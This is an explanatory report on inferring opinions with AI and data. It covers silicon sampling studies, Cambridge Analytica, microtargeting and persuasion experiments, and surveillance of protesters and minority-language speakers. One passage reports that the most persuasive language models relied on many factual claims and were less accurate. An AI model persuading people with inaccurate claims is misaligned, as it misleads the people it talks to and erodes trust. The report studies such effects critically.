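PoSSUM appears to have been competitive with polls that ask people directly. In the states that PoSSUM and each pollster both covered, its error was smaller than that of The New York Times and Siena (by 0.5 points), YouGov (1.1) and CNN (3.3), but larger than that of Morning Consult (by 0.6), Emerson (1.4) and AtlasIntel (2.2). AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that state presidential polls in the final two weeks missed the margin by 3.0 points on average. That figure is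 a simple average, which comes out lower than a root mean square of the same errors, and it comes mostly from swing states, so the fairer comparison is with PoSSUM's 3 points in those states. PoSSUM used one national sample of a size that many pollsters would use for a single state.

Both approaches had trouble with Hispanic voters, who moved sharply towards Trump. PoSSUM missed the shift, which Cerina thinks explains its errors in Arizona and Nevada. In September, Cerina and Duch had reported that Harris's lead among Black and Hispanic voters appeared to be growing. According to AAPOR, ordinary polls also overstated Hispanic support for Harris, and their estimates for the group varied widely between pollsters. These polls also did badly with Republicans in Republican areas and with people who had not voted in 2020.

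An overall estimate can be accurate even when the estimates for groups within it are poor, and this risk is greatest for small groups. PoSSUM's first two polls included only four users from Maine between them, and Cerina and Duch advised readers to discount the estimate for that state.

### Simulated respondents

PoSSUM at least uses recent posts by real people. Silicon sampling does not, and it has a weaker record.

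*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The researchers gave the model 14 traits for each person, such as age, job, religion and ethnicity, and had it answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics in that person's place. They repeated this 30 times for each person.

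The simulated averages missed the true ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate error. (The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average.) The spread of opinion was much less accurate, as the simulated people varied only about a quarter as much as the real ones. One question asked whether the death penalty is justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10. Real Singaporeans averaged 4.7 with a standard deviation of 3.0, while simulated ones averaged 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. On eight of the 27 questions, practically every simulated person gave the same answer.

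A simulated person gave the same answer as the real person about 40% of the time. On the immigration questions, which had three possible answers, random guessing would have matched a third of the time, so giving the model 14 facts about each person improved its accuracy very little. It did better on homosexuality, where it reproduced about two thirds of the variation in real answers. The researchers suggest that the model identifies this as a contested subject in Singapore.

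This kind of flattening can badly distort a group estimate. In the driving-charge district, 35% of older non-graduates support the charge. If a model answers as an opponent every time it simulates one of them, it estimates their support at zero, and its estimate for the whole district drops from 49% to 35%.

One cause may be the instructions researchers give. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), which also deals with Singapore, asked models to respond as "a typical Singaporean" from a given subgroup. This makes sense for getting a single representative answer, but a thousand typical people make a poor sample because everyone unusual is missing. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lam and colleagues got typical people without asking for them.

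Accuracy also varies by group. Lam and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Tan and others, in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Singapore has a Chinese majority, so an accuracy score for the whole population would mostly reflect the group that the model imitates best.

A simulated sample can also match the real share of people who hold each opinion and still miss people who hold particular combinations of opinions. For example, the right share of simulated residents might support the driving charge and the right share might want more buses, but none might oppose the charge and want more buses, even though some real residents do. Kumagae and Kaneko designed a test for this in 2026, using two American surveys and 100 questions from each. For each real respondent, they found the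 simulated respondent whose full set of answers was closest. They took the distance that 95% of real respondents fell within and divided it by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second sample of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

The six language models in the main test scored between 1.20 and 1.37, where lower is better. A method that drew each answer separately at random, in the right proportions, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. A standard statistical model that also tracks which answers go together scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the real respondents' answers. Still, the language models did worse than a method that ignores every link between a person's opinions.

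More computing power helped only a little. Generating 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones did not bring any of the tested models down to 1. Larger models, including the full GPT-5.4, mostly did better than smaller ones and slightly outperformed the random draws on one survey, but none beat the statistical model.

Kumagae and Kaneko found that some models produced simulated people who clustered around a few common sets of answers, while others produced sets of answers unlike those of any real respondent. They connect these failures to a 2025 paper by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who warned that language models standing in for human participants can "flatten" identity groups, making their members too much alike, and "misportray" them, giving them views they do not hold.

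Kumagae and Kaneko did not compare ethnic or religious groups with one another, so their results don't show which groups are worst affected. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) summarises research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that personas can produce stereotypes instead of faithful portraits. The effect was strongest for marginalised groups and for people who belong to several such groups at once.

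Models can also lean towards socially approved answers. Chapala and colleagues found this bias in three models when they asked them American survey questions on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and race. They suspect it comes from training meant to stop models from expressing prejudice. On their questions, the approved answer was always the one more common on the left, so the method under-represents people with conservative views. Rewording the questions in the third person reduced the bias for some models, but most of the improvements did not hold reliably across questions.

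Chapala and colleagues also checked which traits in a persona affected the answers, and found that ideology and party mattered most. This limits how useful the method is to a firm trying to find out people's politics, because the firm doesn't know their ideology or party.

Lam and colleagues think simulated samples can still help researchers form hypotheses or test the wording of a question before a real survey, and a moderate error in the average may be acceptable for those purposes. They advise against using the samples to say what Singaporeans actually believe.

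### Why a good estimate can give bad labels

Suppose the firm gets every group estimate in the driving-charge district exactly right, then labels each resident with the majority view of their type.

| Type | Residents | Support | Label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 2,000 | 70% | Supporter | 600 |
| Young non-graduates | 3,000 | 50% | Either | 1,500 |
| Older graduates | 1,000 | 60% | Supporter | 400 |
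| Older non-graduates | 4,000 | 35% | Opponent | 1,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 49% | | 3,900 |

Labelling all 4,000 older non-graduates as opponents is the best single guess, but it mislabels 1,400 of them. Across the district, 39% of the labels are wrong. More survey data would not help, because the estimates are already perfect. Residents of the same type disagree with one another, and only information about individuals could show who holds which view.

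The labels also give the wrong total. They add up to 60% support if the firm labels young non-graduates as supporters, and 30% if it labels them as opponents. The firm can avoid this error by giving each person a probability of support instead. If it gives every older non-graduate a probability of 35%, and everyone else the figure for their own type, the probabilities add up to the correct 4,900 supporters. But the 35% describes older non-graduates as a group, so it is the same for the 1,400 who support the charge and the 2,600 who oppose it.

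Being right 70% of the time may be good enough for a campaign. Canvassers looking for supporters will find 700 if they knock on the doors of 1,000 young graduates, compared with 490 if they choose 1,000 doors at random. The 300 wasted visits do little harm. The same error rate is harder to defend when a decision about one person depends on the label.

When few people hold an opinion, most of the people a model flags as holding it may not. Suppose 1% of a town's 10,000 residents hold an extreme view, and a model is right 90% of the time, both for people who hold it and for people who don't. The model flags 90 of the 100 holders, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 others, or 990 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, about one in twelve, hold the view.

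The model in this example classifies 90% of the residents correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly, because only 1% of residents hold the view. For at least half of the names on the list to be correct, the model in the example would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the people who do not hold the view.

The scores for GPT-4o come from samples split evenly between the two parties, so they don't apply to a rare opinion. Suppose 100 of 10,000 residents hold an opinion, and a model classifies both holders and non-holders correctly 80% of the time, about as good as the best Reddit result from non-political text. It would flag 2,060 residents, of whom only 80 hold the opinion. An analyst can shorten the list by flagging only the model's most confident guesses, which works to some extent. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* reports that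 GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the single texts it was most confident about and around 0.5, no better than chance, on those it was least confident about. But a stricter threshold also misses more of the people who hold the opinion, and an analyst who doesn't already know some of them can't tell how many.

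## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and did it work?

Cambridge Analytica paid for a Facebook personality quiz and used the answers to score about 30 million American voters, almost none of whom had taken it. American regulators found that the company obtained data by deception. It is much less certain that the scores changed any votes. Experiments suggest that a good message can shift opinions a little, and that tailoring it to the reader usually adds little.

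### From a quiz to 87 million profiles

The fullest official account of the data collection is *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), written by Commissioner Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never answered the complaint, so the Commission accepted its staff's version of the facts without a trial.

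In late 2013 or early 2014, the company learned of research at the University of Cambridge that predicted personality from the public pages people had "liked" on Facebook. The research used a standard scale of five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, liking George W. Bush, hip-hop and the romantic comedy *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could be associated with a conservative and conventional personality. Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell voter profiles to US campaigns, so its affiliate SCL Elections approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university.

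Kogan was an attractive partner because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 it announced that it would end this, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract with SCL Elections in June. Kogan's company agreed to collect Facebook profiles in 11 states, score each person's personality and match the scores to voter records. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid all the costs, which came to more than $500,000.

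Over the summer, a survey firm recruited Americans in four waves and paid them a few dollars each. The questions covered personality, political views and voting habits. The app then asked for access to their Facebook data, and about half refused at first. The company then added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to their profile.

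Kogan used the volunteer method. He trained a model on the survey answers and likes of people who agreed to take part, then applied it to their friends. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages.

The figures quoted for the affair count different things. The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 app users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, put the number of users worldwide at about 300,000. The well-known total of 87 million is Facebook's upper estimate of everyone whose data the app collected, or about 290 people per user. Facebook reported 1,040 users in Britain in one statement and 1,765 in another, but estimated that the app collected data about at least a million people there.

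Cambridge Analytica and SCL received data on fewer people, eventually about 30 million registered US voters. Analysts matched Facebook profiles to the company's existing files by name, date of birth and location. A voter's record could then contain an address, consumer data, a predicted personality, and scores for how often the person voted and how likely they were to be a Republican or a Democrat.

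### How good were the scores?

The ICO began investigating in 2017 and reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In her November 2018 report to Parliament, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote that "we may never know" whether anyone was unknowingly influenced to vote a certain way, but that several organisations had compromised people's privacy rights (quoted in the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics*, 2018).

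In a closing letter that October, the ICO (2020) reported that the company's analysts mostly used free, widely available software and tried several standard types of model to see which predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. It thought the company may have exaggerated its claim to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, since the number of data points varied greatly from person to person. Some of the company's staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their managers were saying in public.

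The models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had trained them. The ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. It gave no accuracy figure, but its informed judgement fits the general rule that models are most accurate for people in their training data. Nearly all the 30 million voters were outside that data.

The use of ordinary methods does not make the affair harmless, because if standard software was enough, any organisation with similar data could do the same. The company also used its partisanship scores to find algorithmic groups that a campaign could target with advertising.

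The ICO suspected that the data played a part in the 2016 US presidential campaign, but it could not establish which data were used in any particular piece of campaigning. It concluded that the company could not have used Kogan's data in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, because those data covered US voters. Many newspapers treated this as clearing the Leave campaigns. Byline Times (2020) called that misreporting, pointing out that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and that informed critics had never made the allegation the ICO dismissed.

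### The "Deterrence" audience

In September 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a leaked database of almost 200 million Americans that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had used. According to its report, *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting*, the campaign had marked 3.5 million Black Americans as "Deterrence", meaning people it hoped would stay at home on election day. The Next Web (2020) reports that an algorithm sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight categories, including core supporters of each side and "deadbeats" who were unlikely to vote.

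Black voters were over-represented in the Deterrence category. In Georgia they made up 61% of the category but 32% of the population, according to SBS's *More than 3.5 million black Americans reportedly targeted by 2016 Trump campaign*. The London Economic reported that in Michigan they made up 33% of the category and 15% of voters. If the database matched the make-up of each state, Black voters were about 3.3 times as likely as other voters to be put in the category in Georgia, and about 2.8 times as likely in Michigan.

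The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020) reports that Trump's re-election campaign called the broadcast "fake news", and that an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material. Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director in 2016, told PBS he was nearly certain that none of his campaigns had targeted African Americans.

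The database shows how somebody classified voters, but not whether race was the reason. Most Black voters support Democrats, so a list of likely Clinton voters whom adverts might discourage from voting would contain many Black people even if the model had used only party and past turnout. The effect on the people listed is the same whether or not the model used race.

A label also doesn't prove that anyone received a particular advert. Facebook would have the best evidence, and civil rights campaigners called on it to release the adverts and targeting information. SBS quotes the investigation as saying that the strategy came before a collapse in the Black vote in states such as Wisconsin. But Barack Obama's absence from the ballot is another likely reason for lower turnout.

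### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

Experiments on targeting can measure the effect of a message separately from the gain from tailoring it. The first comes from comparing people who saw a generic message with people who saw none, and the second from comparing people who saw a tailored message with people who saw the generic one.

The experiments that did most to make personality targeting look powerful tested adverts for consumer products. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They chose audiences by Facebook likes that earlier research had linked to a personality trait. For a beauty retailer, they wrote some adverts for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both types to both audiences. Women who saw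 adverts that matched their presumed personality were about 50% more likely to buy something than women who saw mismatched ones. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women.

The matching adverts were also compared with mismatching ones, which may do worse than ordinary adverts. Another of the three campaigns used a standard advert for comparison, and the gain was smaller. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook's software decides which members of an audience see each advert, and it favours people who seem likely to respond, so the people who saw the two adverts may have differed from the start. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

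Political adverts have small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advert changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The effects also varied little between types of people, which suggests that tailoring adverts to them would make little difference.

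Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found more potential in tailoring in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested policy adverts in advance and used a model to choose the best one for each person. This was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the single best advert. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policy issues tested, and choosing adverts by several traits worked no better than choosing them by one. This suggests that a campaign may get most of the benefit from knowing only a voter's party or age, without a personality profile.

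Language models can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this on 8,587 people and four political issues. GPT-4 wrote some messages using demographic and political details that participants had just given, and others without them. Generic messages raised support for a position by 6.2 percentage points, and tailored ones by 4.8. The difference could easily have been due to chance, so tailoring produced no measurable gain.

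Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a more worrying result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, its lead over humans was smaller and could have been chance. The 81% therefore combines the model's general skill in debate with whatever it gained from tailoring its arguments.

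In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues in total. The conversations shifted opinion by several percentage points, and personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. Training a model to be persuasive raised its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models relied on many factual claims and were less accurate.

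Conversation may matter more than tailoring or advertising. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had a model argue for Kamala Harris with likely Trump voters before the 2024 election. The conversations moved them 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than video adverts usually do. Participants in all these studies had agreed to read or talk about politics, though, whereas voters can scroll past an advert. Much stronger models now exist, so the effect of conversation may have grown, but these studies give no evidence that tailoring accounts for most of it.

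Campaigns also use data to decide whom to contact, which can save money even if everyone gets the same message. The Deterrence category was a list of this kind. The closest experimental test is *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of social media adverts meant to turn voters against Trump and towards Joe Biden in the 2020 election. It compared people who were shown the adverts with people who were not. Average turnout did not change. Among people leaning towards Trump, turnout fell by 0.3 percentage points, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero.

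Trump won Michigan by about 10,000 votes in 2016. With an effect of 0.3 points, a campaign would have had to reach roughly 3.3 million Clinton supporters to keep 10,000 of them at home, but only about 2.3 million people voted for her in the state. Adverts written specifically to discourage people from voting might work better, but they would have to be several times as effective to decide the state on their own.

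### What the penalties were for

None of the main penalties required proof that Cambridge Analytica had swayed a voter. Most concerned what companies had told people about their data. SCL Elections paid an £18,000 fine for ignoring an enforcement notice from the ICO. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, received a seven-year ban on serving as a company director in Britain and accepted restrictions in a settlement with the FTC.

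Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, paid far more. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) describes much of the litigation.

| Year | Case against Facebook or its directors | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FTC: deceiving users about their control over their data | $5 billion | Phillips |
| 2019 | Securities and Exchange Commission: misleading investors about the risk of misuse | $100 million | Kint |
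| 2019 | ICO penalty | £500,000 | ICO |
| 2022 | Users' class action over data sharing | $725 million | Kint |
| 2025 | Shareholders' suit against directors | $190 million | Kint |
| 2026 | Claims by 46 states and two territories | $459.3 million | Kint |

The ICO's £500,000 fine was the legal maximum at the time. The payment to the states was part of a settlement of more than $17 billion over harm to children. The settlement also releases Meta from Cambridge Analytica claims, even those based on facts that have not yet come out. *Meta beerdigt Cambridge Analytica-Verantwortung* (Beckedahl, 2026) notes that the deal came weeks before an important hearing that would have led to more testimony and internal documents.

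New Mexico, which had sued in 2021, went to trial instead. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. Jurors multiplied the statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*), which gave 43,899,725 violations (EPIC, *Meta Fined $25 Billion by New Mexican Court for Violating Privacy*). At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion. The judge set it at $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation.

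Meta says it will appeal, and it has reasonable arguments. The state did not have to show that any particular person had seen a statement or relied on it, and the law professor Eric Goldman thinks the method counted the same people repeatedly. Some of the statements concerned hate speech and misinformation, so the $25 billion does not relate only to Cambridge Analytica.

The FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica shows that the law against deception covered little of the affair. The finding about Facebook data applies only to people who used the app, because only they received the false promise. The company told their friends nothing, so it did not deceive them in this sense, although nobody had asked the friends for permission.

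The data were also difficult to delete. Facebook demanded deletion after press reports in December 2015, and in April 2017 Nix signed a certificate stating that the company had permanently destroyed everything. Staff ran deletion scripts around that time, but the ICO found that they were confused about how well the process had worked. It also found data in personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that people at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto had received some. The FTC concluded that others still held the data or models built from them. Its settlements with Nix and Kogan therefore require them to destroy both the data and any algorithms derived from them, since a model can still score voters after the original profiles are deleted.

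## Who is harmed when a group's opinions are inferred?

Tailored adverts seem to change few votes, and the best-documented harms from inferring opinions have little to do with persuasion. In the clearest case, US officials treated taking part in campus protests as a sign of support for terrorism and tried to deport some participants. Even when nobody makes a decision about a particular person, an estimate can damage a whole group's reputation, and people may stop speaking because they think they are being watched.

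The harms can come from the group estimate, from the attributed label, or from what somebody does with either.

| Who suffers | How it happens | Where the harm arises | Would a more accurate model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | Somebody treats them worse for views the group supposedly holds | Use | Only members who don't hold the views |
| People labelled wrongly | Somebody attributes to them an opinion they don't hold | Label, then use | Yes |
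| The group as a whole | Outsiders stigmatise it, discourage it from voting or repress it | Estimate, then use | No, and it could make repression easier |
| People with no data in the model | An estimate built from other people's data describes them too | Estimate | Partly |
| The public | People say less, or leaders act on a false picture of opinion | Fear of being watched, or the estimate | Only with the false picture |

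If a hostile employer or government uses the model, making it more accurate protects people who would have been wrongly identified as holding an unpopular opinion, but exposes more of the people who do hold it.

### Members treated worse for the group's supposed views

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders, one on foreigners who support terrorism or are hostile to the United States, and one on antisemitism. That March, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had its investigators look into campus protesters. Their work became public in a nine-day trial in Massachusetts, after associations of academics sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials. *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a decision in a related case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises what the Massachusetts judge found. The government told the California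 court that it did not dispute those findings of fact.

Investigators assembled a "Tiger Team" to review about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. The office normally wrote a report on everybody it reviewed, but this time the official in charge understood that he should cover only people who had taken part in protests. Nobody gave him a definition of "supporting terrorist organizations".

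The reports went to the State Department, and Rubio began classifying some of the people in them as deportable. Agents arrested students including Mahmoud Khalil and Rümeysa Öztürk. The grounds officials cited were protest attendance, association with pro-Palestinian groups, social media posts and newspaper opinion pieces. Officials repeatedly acknowledged that none of the reports on the students relied on acts of violence or material support for terrorist groups.

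In these findings, officials consistently described campus protests about Palestine as themselves "pro-Hamas", so anyone who attended one could count as a Hamas supporter, even a student who opposed both the war in Gaza and Hamas. The harm came when the label was used to cancel visas, since a list of names does little damage by itself.

The Massachusetts judge, William Young, ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech because it singled out one viewpoint. The Knight Institute, the free speech organisation that brought the case, reports in its summary, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, that Young set the policy aside in January 2026. An appeals court has suspended the part of that order that would have helped the associations' members challenge changes to their immigration status, and has yet to hear the appeal. The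 California court went further in August 2026, holding that the two legal provisions behind the visa cancellations and deportations are unconstitutional when officials use them to punish protected speech.

The government has a serious argument. Countries routinely refuse entry to people who support terrorism, and the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests* reports Rubio's view that a 1952 statute lets the government deport noncitizens whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. Officials also described visa holders as guests whom the country may choose. The California ruling covers only enforcement based on protected speech, so it leaves room for screening on other grounds.

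None of these findings depend on AI. The team started from names on a website, and checking them was so much work that the agency took analysts off counterterrorism and counterintelligence to do it. The claims about AI come from a different case, which the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other labour unions brought in New York. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke" includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, a description taken from a March 2025 report by the news site Axios. It also alleges that the government's tools could process the online activity of all 55 million people with US visas.

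The mandatory checks are better documented. In cables, the State Department instructed consular officers to check the social media of everyone applying for the main student and exchange visas. In May 2025 the department tested stricter checks on people travelling to Harvard. It extended them to everyone applying for those visas in June, and to skilled workers and their families in December.

In October 2026 the New York court refused to dismiss the unions' case. Femia (2026) welcomed the ruling in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions. The ruling doesn't establish that the allegations about AI are true. The U.S. government (2026) had argued that an order stopping the programme would interfere with administering immigration law.

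If the allegations are right, AI has removed a practical limit on how many people officials can review. Reviewing 5,000 names strained a federal intelligence office, so officials had to be selective. Immigration and Customs Enforcement justified buying one analysis tool by writing that the tool extracts intelligence "that would not be feasible through manual searches alone".

Officials can also infer a person's opinions from their job. In 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. According to the opinion in *CITR v. Rubio* (2026), a coalition of technology researchers alleges that these restrictions grew into a campaign against noncitizens who work on disinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. Some people in those jobs want platforms to remove more posts, but others study how false claims spread or help users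 who have suffered abuse.

### People labelled wrongly

Attending a protest is weak evidence of a person's opinions, even when the attendance record is accurate. In March 2025 a DHS official signed a letter to the State Department about Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident who had taken part in a protest at Barnard College. Someone at the protest had distributed flyers written by Hamas, and the official cited this as a sign of support for a terrorist organisation. Judge Young noted that there was no allegation or evidence that Chung had distributed any.

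Private companies draw similar conclusions from location data. The FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint against an American data broker, describes how this works. When a phone app has space for an advert, it often sends a request to an automated auction. The request contains the phone's advertising identifier, the time and, if location sharing is on, the phone's precise location. Advertisers use this information to decide what to bid.

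The FTC alleges that Mobilewalla took part in these auctions and kept the information even when it lost, although the rules forbade this. By its own estimate, the company collected more than 2 billion identifiers between January 2018 and June 2020, and about 60% of its data came from auctions. It could draw a boundary around the site of a past rally or protest, a technique known as geofencing, and list the phones that had been inside. It often found a person's home address from where their phone was in the evenings. Mobilewalla advertised that it could tell whether someone had attended any political rally in the past five years.

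A list like this shows where phones were, and their owners' opinions are inferred from that. A boundary around a protest also includes the phones of journalists, counter-protesters, police officers and people who work in the shops along the route. A buyer who treats all the phones' owners as supporters will mislabel some of them. The FTC gives no figure for how often this happened.

People had little chance of correcting mistakes about themselves, because most had never dealt with Mobilewalla and did not know it had their data. The company kept the data indefinitely, so a resident wrongly listed as a protester in 2020 could still be on the list years later.

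Automated screening would add errors. If few students support a terrorist organisation, most of those a model flags may not support it, and the same is true of any rare opinion. A human reviewer could clear them, but only by reading every flagged file, which is work the software is meant to save.

Correct labels can do just as much damage as wrong ones. According to the FTC, a group used phone location data to identify, by name, a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with LGBTQ people. That inference concerned his private life, not his politics, but the same method could identify people at a rally. The FTC also alleges that Mobilewalla tried to track where union organisers travelled by drawing a boundary around a workplace.

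### People with no data in the model

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, Mobilewalla published an analysis of the protesters. It reported their race and gender, and what share came from the cities where they protested. It named nobody and gave only totals.

To produce those totals, the company first had to label individual phones. It used the places of worship each phone had visited as evidence of the owner's race. A Mobilewalla employee explained in an internal email that visits to "African-American churches indicate you are likely black". This method can't infer the race of people who don't attend a place of worship, and it mislabels white members of mostly black congregations.

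The phones could represent only some of the protesters, because people who had turned off location sharing or left their phones at home sent no position to an auction. If 10,000 people marched and Mobilewalla had usable data on 2,000, the published shares would still have described the whole march. Protesters who had avoided tracking would have been included in a description based on other people's phones.

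Opinion polls also describe people who didn't take part, which does little harm by itself. The harm is greater when the result can discredit people. For example, an official could use a finding that most marchers came from elsewhere to dismiss a protest as the work of outsiders. This would hurt the local marchers even if the company had no data on them, so people can't avoid the harm by withholding their data.

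A model can also harm people whose data it was not trained on, when someone later applies it to them. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) points out that even if developers train a model so that nothing in it can be traced to the people in its training data, an employer could still use it to learn a job applicant's secrets. The applicant contributed nothing to the model, and the voters Cambridge Analytica scored were in much the same position, because the survey answers it used came from quiz-takers.

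The FTC's case against Mobilewalla ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations, although the agency quotes the company's own emails. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued finalised order against Mobilewalla* dates the final order to 13 January 2025. According to the FTC, the order bans the company from selling sensitive location data and from collecting auction data for anything except taking part in the auction. It was the first time the agency had called that kind of collection an unfair practice. These bans make a report like the one from June 2020 harder to produce, but they cover the collection and sale of individual records. They don't address whether a company should publish a racial profile of a protest from properly obtained data.

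### The group as a whole

A government can act against a community without knowing what any one member thinks. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines Chinese systems for monitoring public opinion in the languages of ethnic minorities. These include Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, according to the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group that worked on the report.

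China's education ministry has set up a laboratory for this work. The laboratory's stated purpose on its website is to "maintain national stability and ethnic unity", according to Turkistan Times' coverage of the report. Its researchers collect internet data from regions where minorities live and extract meaning from text, audio, video and emojis. They aim to build technology to monitor opinion and analyse sentiment online, and say they have built large databases in more than ten minority languages. The Strategist, ASPI's publication, adds that the government supports such models explicitly to monitor and control what people write online, including outside China.

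Monitoring a language used to require people who could read it. A model that can process Uyghur removes much of that need, and can detect rising anger in one town without identifying who is angry. Officials could then send police or cut off a discussion, affecting everyone in the town, including people who had posted nothing. A more accurate model would make this easier, but a less accurate one might lead officials to send police to a town where people had only been joking. Models tend to be less accurate in languages with little written material to train on.

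The evidence of what the researchers intend is strong, because it includes the laboratory's description of its own work. There is weaker evidence of what has happened to anybody as a result. The Human Rights Foundation says that the state "develops and tests" these models, which is a smaller claim than that the police act on their output. The technology also has uses that speakers may welcome, such as translation. Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that China announced a Tibetan language model in November 2025. Such a model could help Tibetan speakers use modern software as well as help the state read their messages.

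Inferring a group's opinions may harm it through elections, as the "Deterrence" audience in the Trump campaign's 2016 database suggests, although nobody has shown which adverts those voters received. Stigma is a more common harm and harder to measure. Suppose researchers accurately estimate that 20% of a religious minority hold an extreme view, compared with 5% of everyone else. Newspapers might correctly report that the minority's members are four times as likely to hold the view, but 80% of the minority don't hold it. If landlords or employers become wary of the whole minority, four in five of the people they turn away will have been suspected of a view they don't hold.

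An ordinary survey can produce the same 20% figure and the same suspicion, so the stigma is not unique to AI. But software can produce such figures more often, for smaller groups, and on subjects people would have refused to answer questions about. Some philosophers think part of the harm is that outsiders define the group's identity, even if nobody treats its members worse.

### The public: silence and false pictures

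People who believe they are being watched may change what they say, even if no model has ever scored them. Researchers and courts call this a chilling effect. The unions in the New York case asked their members in a survey whether they had changed their social media activity because of the government's monitoring, and the EFF reports the results.

| Respondents who had heard of the monitoring | Share who had changed their activity |
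|---|---|
| United Auto Workers, all | Over 60% |
| United Auto Workers, noncitizens | Over 80% |
| Communications Workers of America, all | Over 30% |
| Communications Workers of America, noncitizens | Over 40% |

Members reported posting less, deleting posts and closing accounts, most often to avoid criticising the Trump administration. Some had also stopped going to rallies or being publicly identified with the union. One had decided not to report unpaid wages.

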